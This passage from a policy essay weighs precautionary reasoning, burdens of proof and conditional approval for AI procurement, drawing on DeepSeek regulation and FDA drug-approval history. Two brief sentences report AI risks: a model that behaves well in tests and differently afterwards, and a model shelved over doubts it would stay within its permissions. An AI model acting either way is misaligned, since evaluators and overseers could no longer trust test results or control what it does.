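If the damage continues, a cautious office that puts the chance of reuse at 0.4 would value a pilot at 0.6 × (40 + 100) − 0.4 × (40 + 40) = 52 and declining at 0.6 × 100 = 60. Irreversible harm is therefore enough to turn its decision from a pilot to a refusal. At the best guess of 0.15, the pilot is still worth more, 107 to 85, and declining is better only when the chance of reuse is above one in three. The result also depends on the law, because declining earns nothing in either year if the vendor is never going to answer.

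In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) asked when a decider can reasonably ignore the odds and choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, a rule called maximin. He took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice. The decider must have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, so that an opponent cannot block a project by inventing a disaster.

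These conditions remove most of what is silly about maximin. A decision-maker with little to gain loses little by being too careful, and maximin no longer forbids a useful tool because of an unlikely or minor mishap.

The benefits office does not meet these conditions. It has poor information about the vendor, but it can at least put a range on the chance of reuse. It has a good deal to gain, including shorter waits for claimants. A loss of $300,000 would hurt a county but not ruin it. The condition about unacceptable outcomes does hold for some claimants, because a person hiding from a violent partner could be killed if their address got out. That is a reason to keep the files of people at such risk away from the assistant, but a much weaker reason to withhold every file.

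Suppose a vendor offers the operator of a regional power grid an AI agent that would control the switches without human approval and save about 1% of running costs. The vendor will not name the model or promise notice of updates, and nobody has enough experience with such agents to estimate how often they fail. The worst case is a midwinter blackout that lasts for weeks and kills thousands of people, while customers who already have reliable power would gain little from a slightly lower bill. All of Gardiner's conditions seem to hold, provided that engineers can describe a credible way for the agent to cause such a blackout.

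If the saving is worth 2 units and a blackout would lose 10,000, expected utility favours the agent only when the chance of a blackout is below 2/10,002, or about one in 5,000. The operator does not have precise enough evidence to show that the chance is that low. For the benefits office, by contrast, full use beats declining at any chance of reuse below one in four. A Bayesian could object that the principle is redundant because expected utility leads to the same answer. That is nearly right, but the principle lets the operator explain its refusal to customers and regulators without pretending to know a probability.

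The precautionary argument works only if there is a safe alternative to deployment. If a power grid already fails most winters because its human controllers cannot keep up, refusing to deploy an AI agent does not guarantee safety, and the operator has to compare two dangerous options.

Daniel Steel (2015), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, allows more room to adjust the harm and the knowledge required, but insists that the remedy be proportional to them. For Steel, this has two parts. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a remedy must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the less costly remedy among those that pass. The grid operator could let the agent advise and leave the switches to an engineer. If this prevented the blackout as reliably as a refusal would, refusing would be excessive. (Some AI developers reason in a similar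 way when they add safeguards to a model before anyone has shown that it needs them.)

### Objections to the principle

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids every course of action, because both regulating and leaving things alone create risks. People think the principle guides them only because they notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they notice the dangers of a new technology but overlook the dangers of the old way of doing things because they are used to them.

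If a possible leak is enough to trigger the precautionary principle, so is the benefits office's present backlog, which can leave claimants behind on rent. The evidence of harm is probably better for the backlog than for the vendor. A rule that required the office to reject the assistant would therefore also require it not to keep the present system, so refusing the assistant would fail Steel's consistency test.

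The grid operator can escape the objection because its present system works and refusing to deploy the AI risks no comparable disaster. Steel replies to Sunstein along these lines, arguing that once someone specifies how bad the harm must be and how much evidence is needed, the precautionary principle often rules out only one of the two options. Sunstein himself defends a narrower principle against catastrophe for cases where the probabilities are unknown, which is fairly close to Gardiner's position.

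Martin Peterson made a more radical objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He reads the principle as a rule for comparing acts: if one act is more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, and the two fatal outcomes are equally bad, the decider should choose the other act. Peterson proved that no ranking of acts can satisfy this rule along with three other requirements for rational choice. Roughly, the ranking must cover all the acts and contain no cycles; an act that does at least as well as another in every possible situation must not rank below it; and a large enough increase in the likelihood of a good outcome must be able to make up for some small increase in the likelihood of a fatal one.

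The precautionary rule conflicts most clearly with the requirement about trade-offs. Suppose a new control system would raise the chance of a deadly blackout from 10 in a million to 11 in a million, but would almost certainly halve everyone's electricity bills. The precautionary rule forbids deploying it, and would do so even if it made electricity free. Anyone who thinks some benefit could justify the extra one-in-a-million risk has to give up the rule.

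*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) disputes several of Peterson's premises, including the trade-off requirement, since some losses may have no common measure with any gain. It also disputes Peterson's reading of the principle, which seems to be the weak point in Peterson's argument for decisions about opaque AI systems. Peterson's rule requires knowing which act is more likely to be fatal. Gardiner's is for people who have no reliable likelihoods, so Peterson's theorem does not directly apply to it. The theorem does apply to a buyer who always chooses the product with the lowest chance of disaster, whatever the benefits.

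The most practical objection is that refusing a useful system causes harms that few people see. A claimant who loses money because of a bad summary can complain, and a newspaper may report it, but one who waits six extra weeks because the office turned down the assistant will probably never learn that there was a choice. Officials who expect blame only for visible harms will refuse too often, and can justify their refusals as precaution.

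Defenders of the principle can accept all this. The European Commission requires decision-makers to consider the drawbacks of inaction as well as of action, though it gives public health more weight than economic considerations. Gardiner goes further and excludes any case where there is a lot to gain. His version therefore gives no guidance on most ordinary purchases, where the benefits are real and the worst outcome is bad but bearable.

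### Italy's order against DeepSeek

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stopped the DeepSeek chatbot service largely because it could not get adequate answers about data. Millions of people had downloaded the chatbot within days of its launch. On 28 January, the Garante wrote to the two Chinese companies behind it and gave them 20 days to reply. According to its press release, *IA* (2025), the Garante asked which personal data the companies collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China. It also asked what information they used to train the model and, if they had gathered personal data from the web, how they informed the people concerned.

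The companies replied the next day without answering most of this. According to the order that followed, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), they said that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to them. The Garante found that the app was gone, but that the website still worked in Italy and existing users could still log in. It concluded that DeepSeek was serving people in Italy and that the law applied.

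On 30 January, 18 days before the original deadline, the Garante (2025) called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and announced that it had ordered the companies to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a review of how regulators responded to the company, describes this as the first ban by a Western authority.

The Garante issued the order under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. It found that the companies had broken several GDPR articles. They had breached the duty to cooperate under Article 31 by failing to clarify the main facts about their data processing when the regulator asked. Their privacy policy was available only in English and did not give a specific legal justification for each use of data.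 They kept users' data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires, and they had not appointed a representative in the EU. The order took effect as soon as the companies received it, and they had 60 days to challenge it in court.

The order had no end date. The Garante opened an investigation and left any further decisions until it concluded. DeepSeek was more forthcoming with Italy's competition and consumer authority (AGCM), which asked whether the company adequately warned users that the chatbot can produce false information. According to AGCM, DeepSeek submitted a written defence and answered its questions on 22 September 2025. AGCM closed the case in exchange for binding commitments, as Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reported in January. It also closed cases against Mistral and NOVA AI on the basis of commitments, according to its *The Italian Competition Authority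 secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*. DeepSeek could evidently answer a European regulator when it chose to, but this case concerned warnings about false output, not the Garante's questions about data.

Most of the Garante's order against DeepSeek was ordinary enforcement, though it sounds like a precaution when Romano, in a legal commentary, attributes it to the opacity of DeepSeek's data processing. Under the GDPR, the companies' failure to explain that processing was itself a violation, and other violations were visible in their privacy policy, so the Garante did not have to guess what they were hiding. The timing was precautionary, because the Garante acted urgently, before it had finished investigating, and the order describes no actual injury to any user. No such law requires the benefits office's vendor to answer its questions. If the vendor doesn't answer, the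 office has to justify refusing the system by the harm it fears.

### Bans on government devices

Governments elsewhere had more freedom because they were acting as customers. LexBlog reports that Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek through their executive branches, and that lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills to keep Chinese AI models off state devices. Virginia's order covers employees' devices, contractors using state equipment, and anyone on a state wireless network, but residents can still use the chatbot at home.

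The US Department of Homeland Security followed with a broader order, dated 24 July 2026 and published in October. It told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and to remove those they had, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek's technology. Agencies with a "compelling justification" could request exceptions within 60 days. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the order at length.

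The department's action is much closer to precaution than the Italian order. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that, under the 2018 statute the department used, a council of federal officials reviews public and non-public information about whether a supplier poses a national security risk, then recommends exclusion or removal. The supplier does not need to have broken any law. The department's reasons are mostly about what could happen: Chinese law gives the authorities wide access to private companies' infrastructure, prompts "may" carry sensitive data to China, and the models "may contain malware".

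The order does fairly well on the Commission's tests when applied to DeepSeek's own app. The harm is specific, the servers are in China, and Bot Mutiny notes that the department cited outside research that found critical vulnerabilities in the iOS version. Agencies give up little because they can use other chatbots. A product's origin is relevant if it determines which government can demand the data, even though China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching national security too far and the Commission warns against treating products differently because of where they come from.

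The case for removing other companies' tools is weaker. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and an American company can run one on its own servers without sending prompts to China, which largely removes the worry about Chinese servers. The model itself could still contain malware or other flaws, but vulnerabilities in a phone app are poor evidence of that. An agency that wanted a proportional remedy could require the vendor to host the model in the United States and block it from contacting outside servers, then decide whether the remaining risk justified removal.

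The House of Representatives handled an American product in roughly this way. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the House banned Microsoft's Copilot assistant in April 2024 because congressional data might reach cloud services the House had not approved. In September 2025, the House announced that it would introduce Copilot with additional legal and data protections.

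## The burden of proof on the developer, as in drug approval

Even a well-justified refusal to deploy a system leaves open who has to find the missing facts. The benefits office can decline the assistant and wait for answers about retention, but the vendor can wait too. A burden of proof assigns the work to one side, which loses if the evidence never arrives.

### Burdens and standards

Lawyers distinguish two burdens of proof. A party with the burden of production has to put forward enough evidence for a court to consider the question. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if the court is still unconvinced after hearing all the evidence. The standard of proof is how convinced the court has to be. In most American civil cases, claimants have to show that their account is more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

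The burden of persuasion changes the result only when the evidence doesn't settle the case. On the invented payoffs used earlier, full use of the assistant beats a pilot only if the chance that the vendor reuses the files is below 18.75%. The office puts that chance between 5% and 40%, so whichever side has the burden fails to meet it. The office therefore runs a pilot at most if the vendor has to show that the chance is below 18.75%, but adopts the assistant fully if a sceptical official has to show that it is above. If an audit narrowed the range to between 2% and 10%, the vendor would win no matter who had the burden.

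The burden of proof overlaps with the precautionary principle, since the Wingspread version of the principle places a burden on the proponent. Most versions, though, only cover how a decision-maker should act while facts are missing. A burden of proof also determines who has to supply the facts, and a clear standard sets how much that party must supply. The standard has to be achievable. If the office demanded proof that the assistant will never leave anything important out of a summary, it would in effect be banning the assistant, because nobody could supply that proof.

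It makes sense to put the burden of proof on whoever can most easily establish the fact. For retention, that is the vendor. The vendor can't measure errors on this county's files by itself because the office has the files, but the office could still make the vendor pay for the test and bear the consequences of a poor result.

### How US drug law shifted the burden

In 1937, a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of the antibacterial drug sulfanilamide that contained diethylene glycol, a poison. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Massengill had not tested the liquid for toxicity, and no law required it to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

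Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Companies now had the burden of production, meaning they had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could go ahead.

In September 1960, Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety evidence was poor. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period, and asked for more data, partly because of reports of nerve damage. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Merrell later withdrew its application. More than 10,000 affected children were born worldwide. The FDA knew of 17 in the United States, where Merrell had given tablets to doctors in a loosely run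 trial.

Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects when she first withheld approval. She only had to notice that Merrell had not shown it to be safe. This is probably the best argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer when the possible harms are unclear. The European Commission's version of precaution instead requires a regulator to have reasonable grounds for concern about a particular effect. Kelsey had such grounds for nerve damage, but the main danger turned out to be birth defects.

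Under the 1962 amendments to the act, the FDA had to approve each new drug before a company could sell it, whereas before it only had to not object. The amendments also required "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The evidence requirement was a slightly odd response to thalidomide, which did work as a sedative, but Congress had already been investigating the drug industry's prices and claims, and the scandal gave the bill the support it needed.

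The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) sets out the statutory definition of substantial evidence, which specifies the type of evidence required but not how likely the drug must be to work. The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and qualified experts must be able to conclude from it, fairly and responsibly, that the drug will do what its label claims.

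### From the first trial to a decision

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this system approval regulation, in which a company has to test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may continue. A company first tests a drug on animals, then registers it with the FDA for study in humans. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, usually in healthy people. Phase II and III trials examine safety and effectiveness in patients. The FDA sees the trials and their results at roughly the same time as the company, so the company has little chance to run ten trials and show the FDA the best two. AI developers, by contrast, mostly choose which of their own test results to publish.

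The company then submits a large application containing the trial results, manufacturing data and a proposed label. FDA reviewers have to decide whether the trials separate the drug's effect from spontaneous recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. To make this possible, the trials need a comparison group and usually assign patients to treatments at random. Under the usual statistical threshold, a drug with no effect would have a 2.5% chance of passing. The benefit must also be large enough to matter to patients.

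The FDA can refuse to approve an effective drug, because it must also find the drug safe. Every drug has adverse effects, so "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks when patients use the drug as the label directs. According to the FDA, a drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit.

For decades, the FDA generally expected two successful trials of a drug's effectiveness. In 1997, Congress confirmed that one could be enough if other evidence supported it (Arnall Golden Gregory, *A Guide to FDA’s Evolving Interpretation*, 2020). In February 2026, Prasad, who then ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, and Makary, then the agency's commissioner, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default.

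They acknowledged the statistical case for two trials. Of 10,000 drugs with no effect, about 250 would pass one trial by chance, and only about six would pass two. But they argued that companies now understand the biology well enough that they seldom test inert substances, and that a single trial costs between $30 million and $150 million.

Both men have since left those posts, but the FDA's revised draft guidance of June 2026 keeps the new default. It calls for either a "highly persuasive" trial or strong confirmatory evidence, such as good trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) says the draft largely describes what the agency already does. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had just one pivotal trial. In *Changes in evidence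 used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) found that the most common number of supporting studies had been one since 2017, and worries that the evidence has become weaker.

Whether one trial is enough depends on how likely the drug was to work before the trial. If half of the drugs entering a final trial work, and the trial detects 80% of those that do, about 3% of the drugs that pass will be useless. If only one drug in ten works, that share rises to about 22%, and a second trial would reduce it to less than 1%. The draft guidance makes the same point without the numbers. A single trial at the usual threshold may let through too many false positives if scientists do not understand the disease or how the drug acts on it.

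### Unknown mechanisms and undisclosed ingredients

The FDA can approve a drug when nobody knows how it works. It approved lithium for mania in 1970, and lithium's label still describes the mechanism as unknown. A controlled trial can show that a drug causes patients to improve without showing how. But a company that can't explain how its drug works may need stronger evidence that it does. Prasad and Makary list a "nebulous" mechanism among the reasons the FDA may still demand more than one trial.

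The rules on composition are much stricter. A company has to tell the FDA what is in the drug and how and where it is made. It files some of this information even before the first trial in humans, though the FDA (2026) has told companies to stop sending more than that stage requires. After approval, the company must report changes to the manufacturing process and get permission before making major ones. The FDA keeps trade secrets confidential, so the company can disclose them to the regulator without revealing them to competitors.

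A supplier can keep its methods secret from the drug company it supplies. It sends the details directly to the FDA in a drug master file, and the drug company cites the file in its application without reading it.

There are good reasons to treat the two kinds of ignorance differently. Nobody may know a drug's mechanism, and a trial partly makes up for that. But the manufacturer knows the drug's composition, and if it kept this secret, the trial would lose much of its value, because nobody else could check that the pills in the pharmacy are the same as those in the trial.

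Buyers of AI often lack both kinds of knowledge. The benefits office can't learn why the assistant left a hospital admission out of a summary, and it can't learn which model the vendor uses or when that model will change. By the standards of drug law, the office could accept the first gap if the assistant did well in a proper test, but it should not accept the second. It could negotiate by dropping its demand for explanations and insisting on a named version, written retention terms and notice of changes.

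Training data is harder to classify. The developer knows what it is, as a drug manufacturer knows its ingredients. But although a chemist can check a new batch of pills against a list of ingredients, the office could not use a list of data sources to check whether it is still using the model it tested. A fixed, verifiable version number would be better for that check. Information about training data is mainly useful for deciding which faults to test for.

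Something like a drug master file would help when the vendor lacks an answer because the developer won't share it. The developer could disclose the facts in confidence to a reviewer, and the vendor could rely on the reviewer's finding. But no agency has the power to demand such a file for a county's summarising tool, or a legal duty to keep it secret.

Drug law also suggests that buyers should test AI more thoroughly because so little is known about how it works. Vendors sometimes argue that it is unfair to ask much of them because nobody can explain these models, but the FDA draws nearly the opposite conclusion about drugs.

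### The cost of a wrong refusal

A regulator can approve a bad product or refuse a good one, and a stricter standard of proof makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. If a wrong approval causes a loss of A and a wrong refusal causes a loss of R, a decider who wants to minimize the expected loss should approve only when the probability that the product is good is at least A / (A + R). For the benefits office, choosing between full use and declining, A is 300 and R is 100, which gives the same cut-off as before. The office should choose full use only if it is at least 75% sure that the vendor deletes the files.

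Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, applied this reasoning to clinical trials. Let α be the chance that a useless drug passes a trial and β the chance that a working drug fails it. In a trial of a given size, lowering α raises β. In simplified form, the task is to minimise

P(useless) · α · (cost of approving a useless drug) + P(works) · β · (cost of refusing a working drug)

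They used data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States to estimate the relative harm of approving an ineffective drug and rejecting an effective one. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and which they treated as having no existing therapy, the best value of α was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the standard 2.5%. At that threshold, a useless drug would have roughly a one in four chance of passing. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best value was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual threshold is too lenient.

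These figures depend on how the researchers converted suffering into costs, and patients might weigh side effects and lost time differently. The main result doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though: a single threshold for all diseases is too strict for some and too loose for others. The FDA already departs from the single threshold to some extent. Its 2026 draft allows a level above 2.5% in some cases, particularly for severe diseases without good treatments, because of the risk of "rejecting or delaying" an effective therapy. (Accelerated approval, which lets some drugs reach patients before their benefit is certain, has a similar justification.)

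In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known argument that drug law is too strict overall. The number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the 1962 amendments. Peltzman estimated how many drugs would have appeared without the amendments and used sales data to work out what patients had lost. If doctors had been wasting money on useless drugs before 1962, sales of those drugs should have dropped as doctors learned they didn't work, but he found little sign of this. He concluded that the amendments did more harm than good, with a net loss equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

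Critics replied that the law was not the only cause of the decline, which had begun before 1962. In a 1978 study, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where regulation was lighter. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The law therefore probably explains only part of the American decline.

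Peltzman's use of sales data seems the weaker part of the argument. A doctor whose patient recovers can't easily tell whether the drug was responsible, so steady sales do not show that a drug works. The FDA later reviewed drugs that had gone on sale between 1938 and 1962, when companies had to show only safety. By 1984, it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, so doctors had evidently been prescribing many drugs for years without noticing that they didn't work.

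The 1962 law probably delayed some good drugs and removed many bad ones, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the net effect. But the FDA's review is a useful warning for the benefits office, whose vendor will probably offer testimonials from other counties. Caseworkers who read only the summaries can't see what the assistant left out, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the assistant works.

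### Proposals for an FDA for AI

*Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, argues for applying the FDA's approach to foundation models. It draws mainly on the rules for high-risk medical devices, which often contain software. It also proposes safeguards at every stage of the supply chain, as Digital Watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons* notes. The basic reason for shifting the burden to developers, according to the AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?*, is that otherwise the public or an enforcement agency has to find the harm, often long after it has happened.

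A regulator would also have more leverage than a single buyer, since a developer that refuses to answer one county loses only one small sale. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company has to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug.

But Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug-style approval would suit the most advanced general-purpose models. The FDA regulates a molecule that stays the same, but companies can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear which of these changes create a new product that needs its own approval. Failed drugs are also fairly harmless on a shelf, whereas someone could steal an unapproved model and use it.

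They also doubt that regulators would know what to test. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and have standard ways to measure it. For a general-purpose model, nobody has a complete list of possible harms or an agreed measure of success, and there is no defined group to run a trial on, as there is with patients who have a particular disease. Testers can try to make a model misbehave, but they tend to try only what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests of financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

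These problems are much smaller for a product with one purpose. The AI Now Institute (2024) concluded that the FDA's approach transfers best to particular applications and may be unworkable for the models they are built on. The benefits office has a defined population, its claimants, and could choose a clear endpoint, such as the share of claims that caseworkers decide wrongly. It could randomly assign files to caseworkers with and without the assistant, then have experienced reviewers check the decisions without knowing which ones involved it. The FDA already reviews single-purpose AI products, and by May 2024 it had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, according to *Certified Safe* (2024).

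*Certified Safe* nevertheless supports approval for frontier models, the most capable ones, provided that governments first build the necessary expertise and tools. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called for an FDA-style system, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. According to IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said that satisfying the FDA about a new drug takes around a billion dollars' worth of work and that AI companies should face at least this kind of requirement. OpenAI had recently shelved a new model because tests raised doubts about whether it would stay within its permissions. Under Hinton's proposal, a regulator would decide whether to release such a model instead of the company.

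American law is still far from this. California's 2025 frontier AI law makes large developers publish information about how they manage severe risks, but they do not need permission to release a model. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, examines the law's first year. On 4 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a proposed *AI Threat Prevention Act* that would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy dangerous systems. The institute notes that no federal law now requires a risk evaluation before release.

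Congress may choose a different model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) suggested that the industry and the Trump administration could agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could probably hire experts and update its tests faster than a federal agency, but the companies that bear the burden of proof would have more influence over the standard they must meet.

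Lorica (2026), who is generally sceptical of new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* who would set the criteria and decide that a model is safe enough. Without an answer, a burden of proof would give the regulator little more than a power to refuse. The history of drug approval suggests that the criteria need not be complete at the start. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA's standards developed alongside the science of clinical trials. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938, when that science was still young, and did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962.

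## Conditional approval, in drug regulation and in AI pilots

The FDA took decades to develop its standards, but a county office has to decide within months. It can give conditional approval instead of a final yes or no. Conditional approval permits use of a product now, requires more evidence later, and can be withdrawn. American drug regulators have granted it since 1992, and a pilot of an AI system is an informal version of it.

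### The value of keeping options open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible decisions, such as building over a wild valley. A government that builds can't restore the valley if people later come to value it more than the buildings, but a government that waits can still build next year. When the government expects to learn more, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out, even if the government doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is a chance to learn.

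Suppose the benefits office plans for three years and puts the chance that the vendor keeps the files at 0.15. An audit at the end of the first year will show whether the vendor does. The office will stop using the assistant if the vendor keeps the files, and will use it fully in the second and third years if the vendor deletes them.

With the invented payoffs used earlier, and if the harm ends when use ends, full use from the start is worth 0.85 × 300 − 0.15 × 300 = 210. A pilot followed by a decision is worth 0.85 × (40 + 200) − 0.15 × 40 = 198, so the office should start with full use.

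If the files kept by the vendor continue to cause the same loss every year, the expected value of full use from the start falls to 0.85 × 300 − 0.15 × 900 = 120, while that of the pilot falls only to 0.85 × 240 − 0.15 × 120 = 186. The pilot now ranks above full use because the loss is irreversible.

The next table adds the case with no audit, in which the office moves to full use after the first year because that still looks best at 0.15. (It assumes that the loss never exceeds 300 in a year.)

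| First-year choice | No audit | Audit, harm ends with use | Audit, harm continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full use | 120 | 210 | 120 |
| Pilot | 108 | 198 | 186 |
| Decline | 80 | 170 | 170 |

If the harm ends with use, the audit adds 90 to every option, so it is no reason to start small. If the harm continues, the audit adds nothing to full use, because the office learns the truth too late to act on it. It adds 78 to the pilot, which is the pilot's option value. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that option value differs from the value of the information in the whole decision. The audit is worth 186 − 120 = 66 to the office, the value of the pilot with an audit minus the value of full use, which the office would have chosen if it expected no audit.

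The pilot isn't always the best way to keep options open, because it also requires handing over some files. When the harm continues, full use is best if the chance of reuse is below about 7%, and declining for the first year is best if it is above 25%.

The effects of delay can be irreversible too. A claimant evicted while waiting for a decision does not get the flat back when the office adopts the assistant a year later. The theory that irreversibility should make a decider hold back also has exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the theory holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it can fail for a decider who strongly prefers an even flow of benefits over time.

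### Accelerated approval and its European counterpart

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while promising drugs went through full trials. *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), the FDA's draft guide for companies, describes how it works now. The drug must treat a serious condition and offer something that existing treatments do not. The company then runs a trial that measures a surrogate endpoint, which is a sign that appears earlier than the benefit patients care about and is "reasonably likely" to predict it. In cancer, the surrogate is often whether tumours shrink, which doctors can see within months, while a difference in survival may take years to appear.

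If the surrogate improves enough, the FDA approves the drug and the company can sell it. By the date of approval, the FDA must have set the terms of a confirmatory trial, which tests whether patients live longer or feel better. The label must state that the benefit is uncertain. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to an ordinary one. It can withdraw the approval if the trial fails, if the company does not pursue the trial diligently, if other evidence shows that the drug is not safe or effective, or if the company promotes it misleadingly.

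Companies often finished these trials late. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) reports that federal inspectors found in 2022 that 104 drugs had incomplete trials, and that the trials for 35 of them were past their original completion dates. One reason is that once patients can get a drug from their doctor, they have little incentive to join a trial where they might get the comparison treatment instead.

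Congress responded in late 2022 with a law that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. Companies must now report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. But most of these powers are optional, as a law professor pointed out in KUNC's *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (2023), so their effect depends on whether the agency uses them. It seems to be using its powers more. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 25 withdrawals of cancer approvals since 2021, compared with six between 1999 and 2021, though the increase began before the new law.

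The European Union's version, conditional marketing authorisation, dates from 2006. It also covers serious diseases with unmet needs and requires the company to supply fuller data later. The main difference is that a European authorisation lasts one year and the company has to apply to renew it, whereas an American accelerated approval continues until the FDA withdraws it. The European default is much stricter in theory, but regulators can keep renewing an authorisation. Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received a conditional authorisation in 2014 and kept it until March 2025, when the European Commission refused to renew it.

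### How often the evidence arrives

*Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), a summary from the American Association for Cancer Research, describes the most useful test of the American system. Liu and colleagues checked whether confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life on the 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. They chose that period so that each drug had had more than five years to produce a result.

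Only 20 of the drugs (43%) had shown such a benefit. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, so at least nine were converted without a demonstrated benefit. Another 10 (22%) had left the market, and seven (15%) were still waiting for trial results after a median of 6.3 years. Those seven might still show a benefit, and longer follow-up might reveal one in some of the other drugs that had not.

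Liu and colleagues also examined the evidence behind all 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023. Survival was the basis for 40% of them. Most of the others rested on another surrogate, such as how long patients went before their cancer grew. In these cases, the company met the condition without supplying the fact missing at the start.

To assess whether early access was still worthwhile, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated how many people on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, took drugs for 90 cancer uses while the approval was still provisional. They then used survival results from trials to model what these patients gained. Of the roughly 179,000 people who took the drugs, 45% received one that extends life, and another 17% received one for a use that later lost its approval. In total, patients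 gained about 76,000 years of life, and Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 per year gained.

Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of the gain, so conditional approval can be worthwhile even if most of the products disappoint, as long as a few are very good. This argument is weaker for the benefits office. The best possible assistant would save a good deal of time, but it would not make up for many bad assistants the way a drug that adds years of life can make up for many bad drugs.

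### Makena and Aduhelm

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011 based on a placebo-controlled trial of 463 women, according to *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The larger confirmatory trial found no benefit, but its results did not come out until 2019, according to BioPharma Dive. By then the drug had been on sale for eight years. Makena's sales were $387 million in 2017 alone, according to Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey*.

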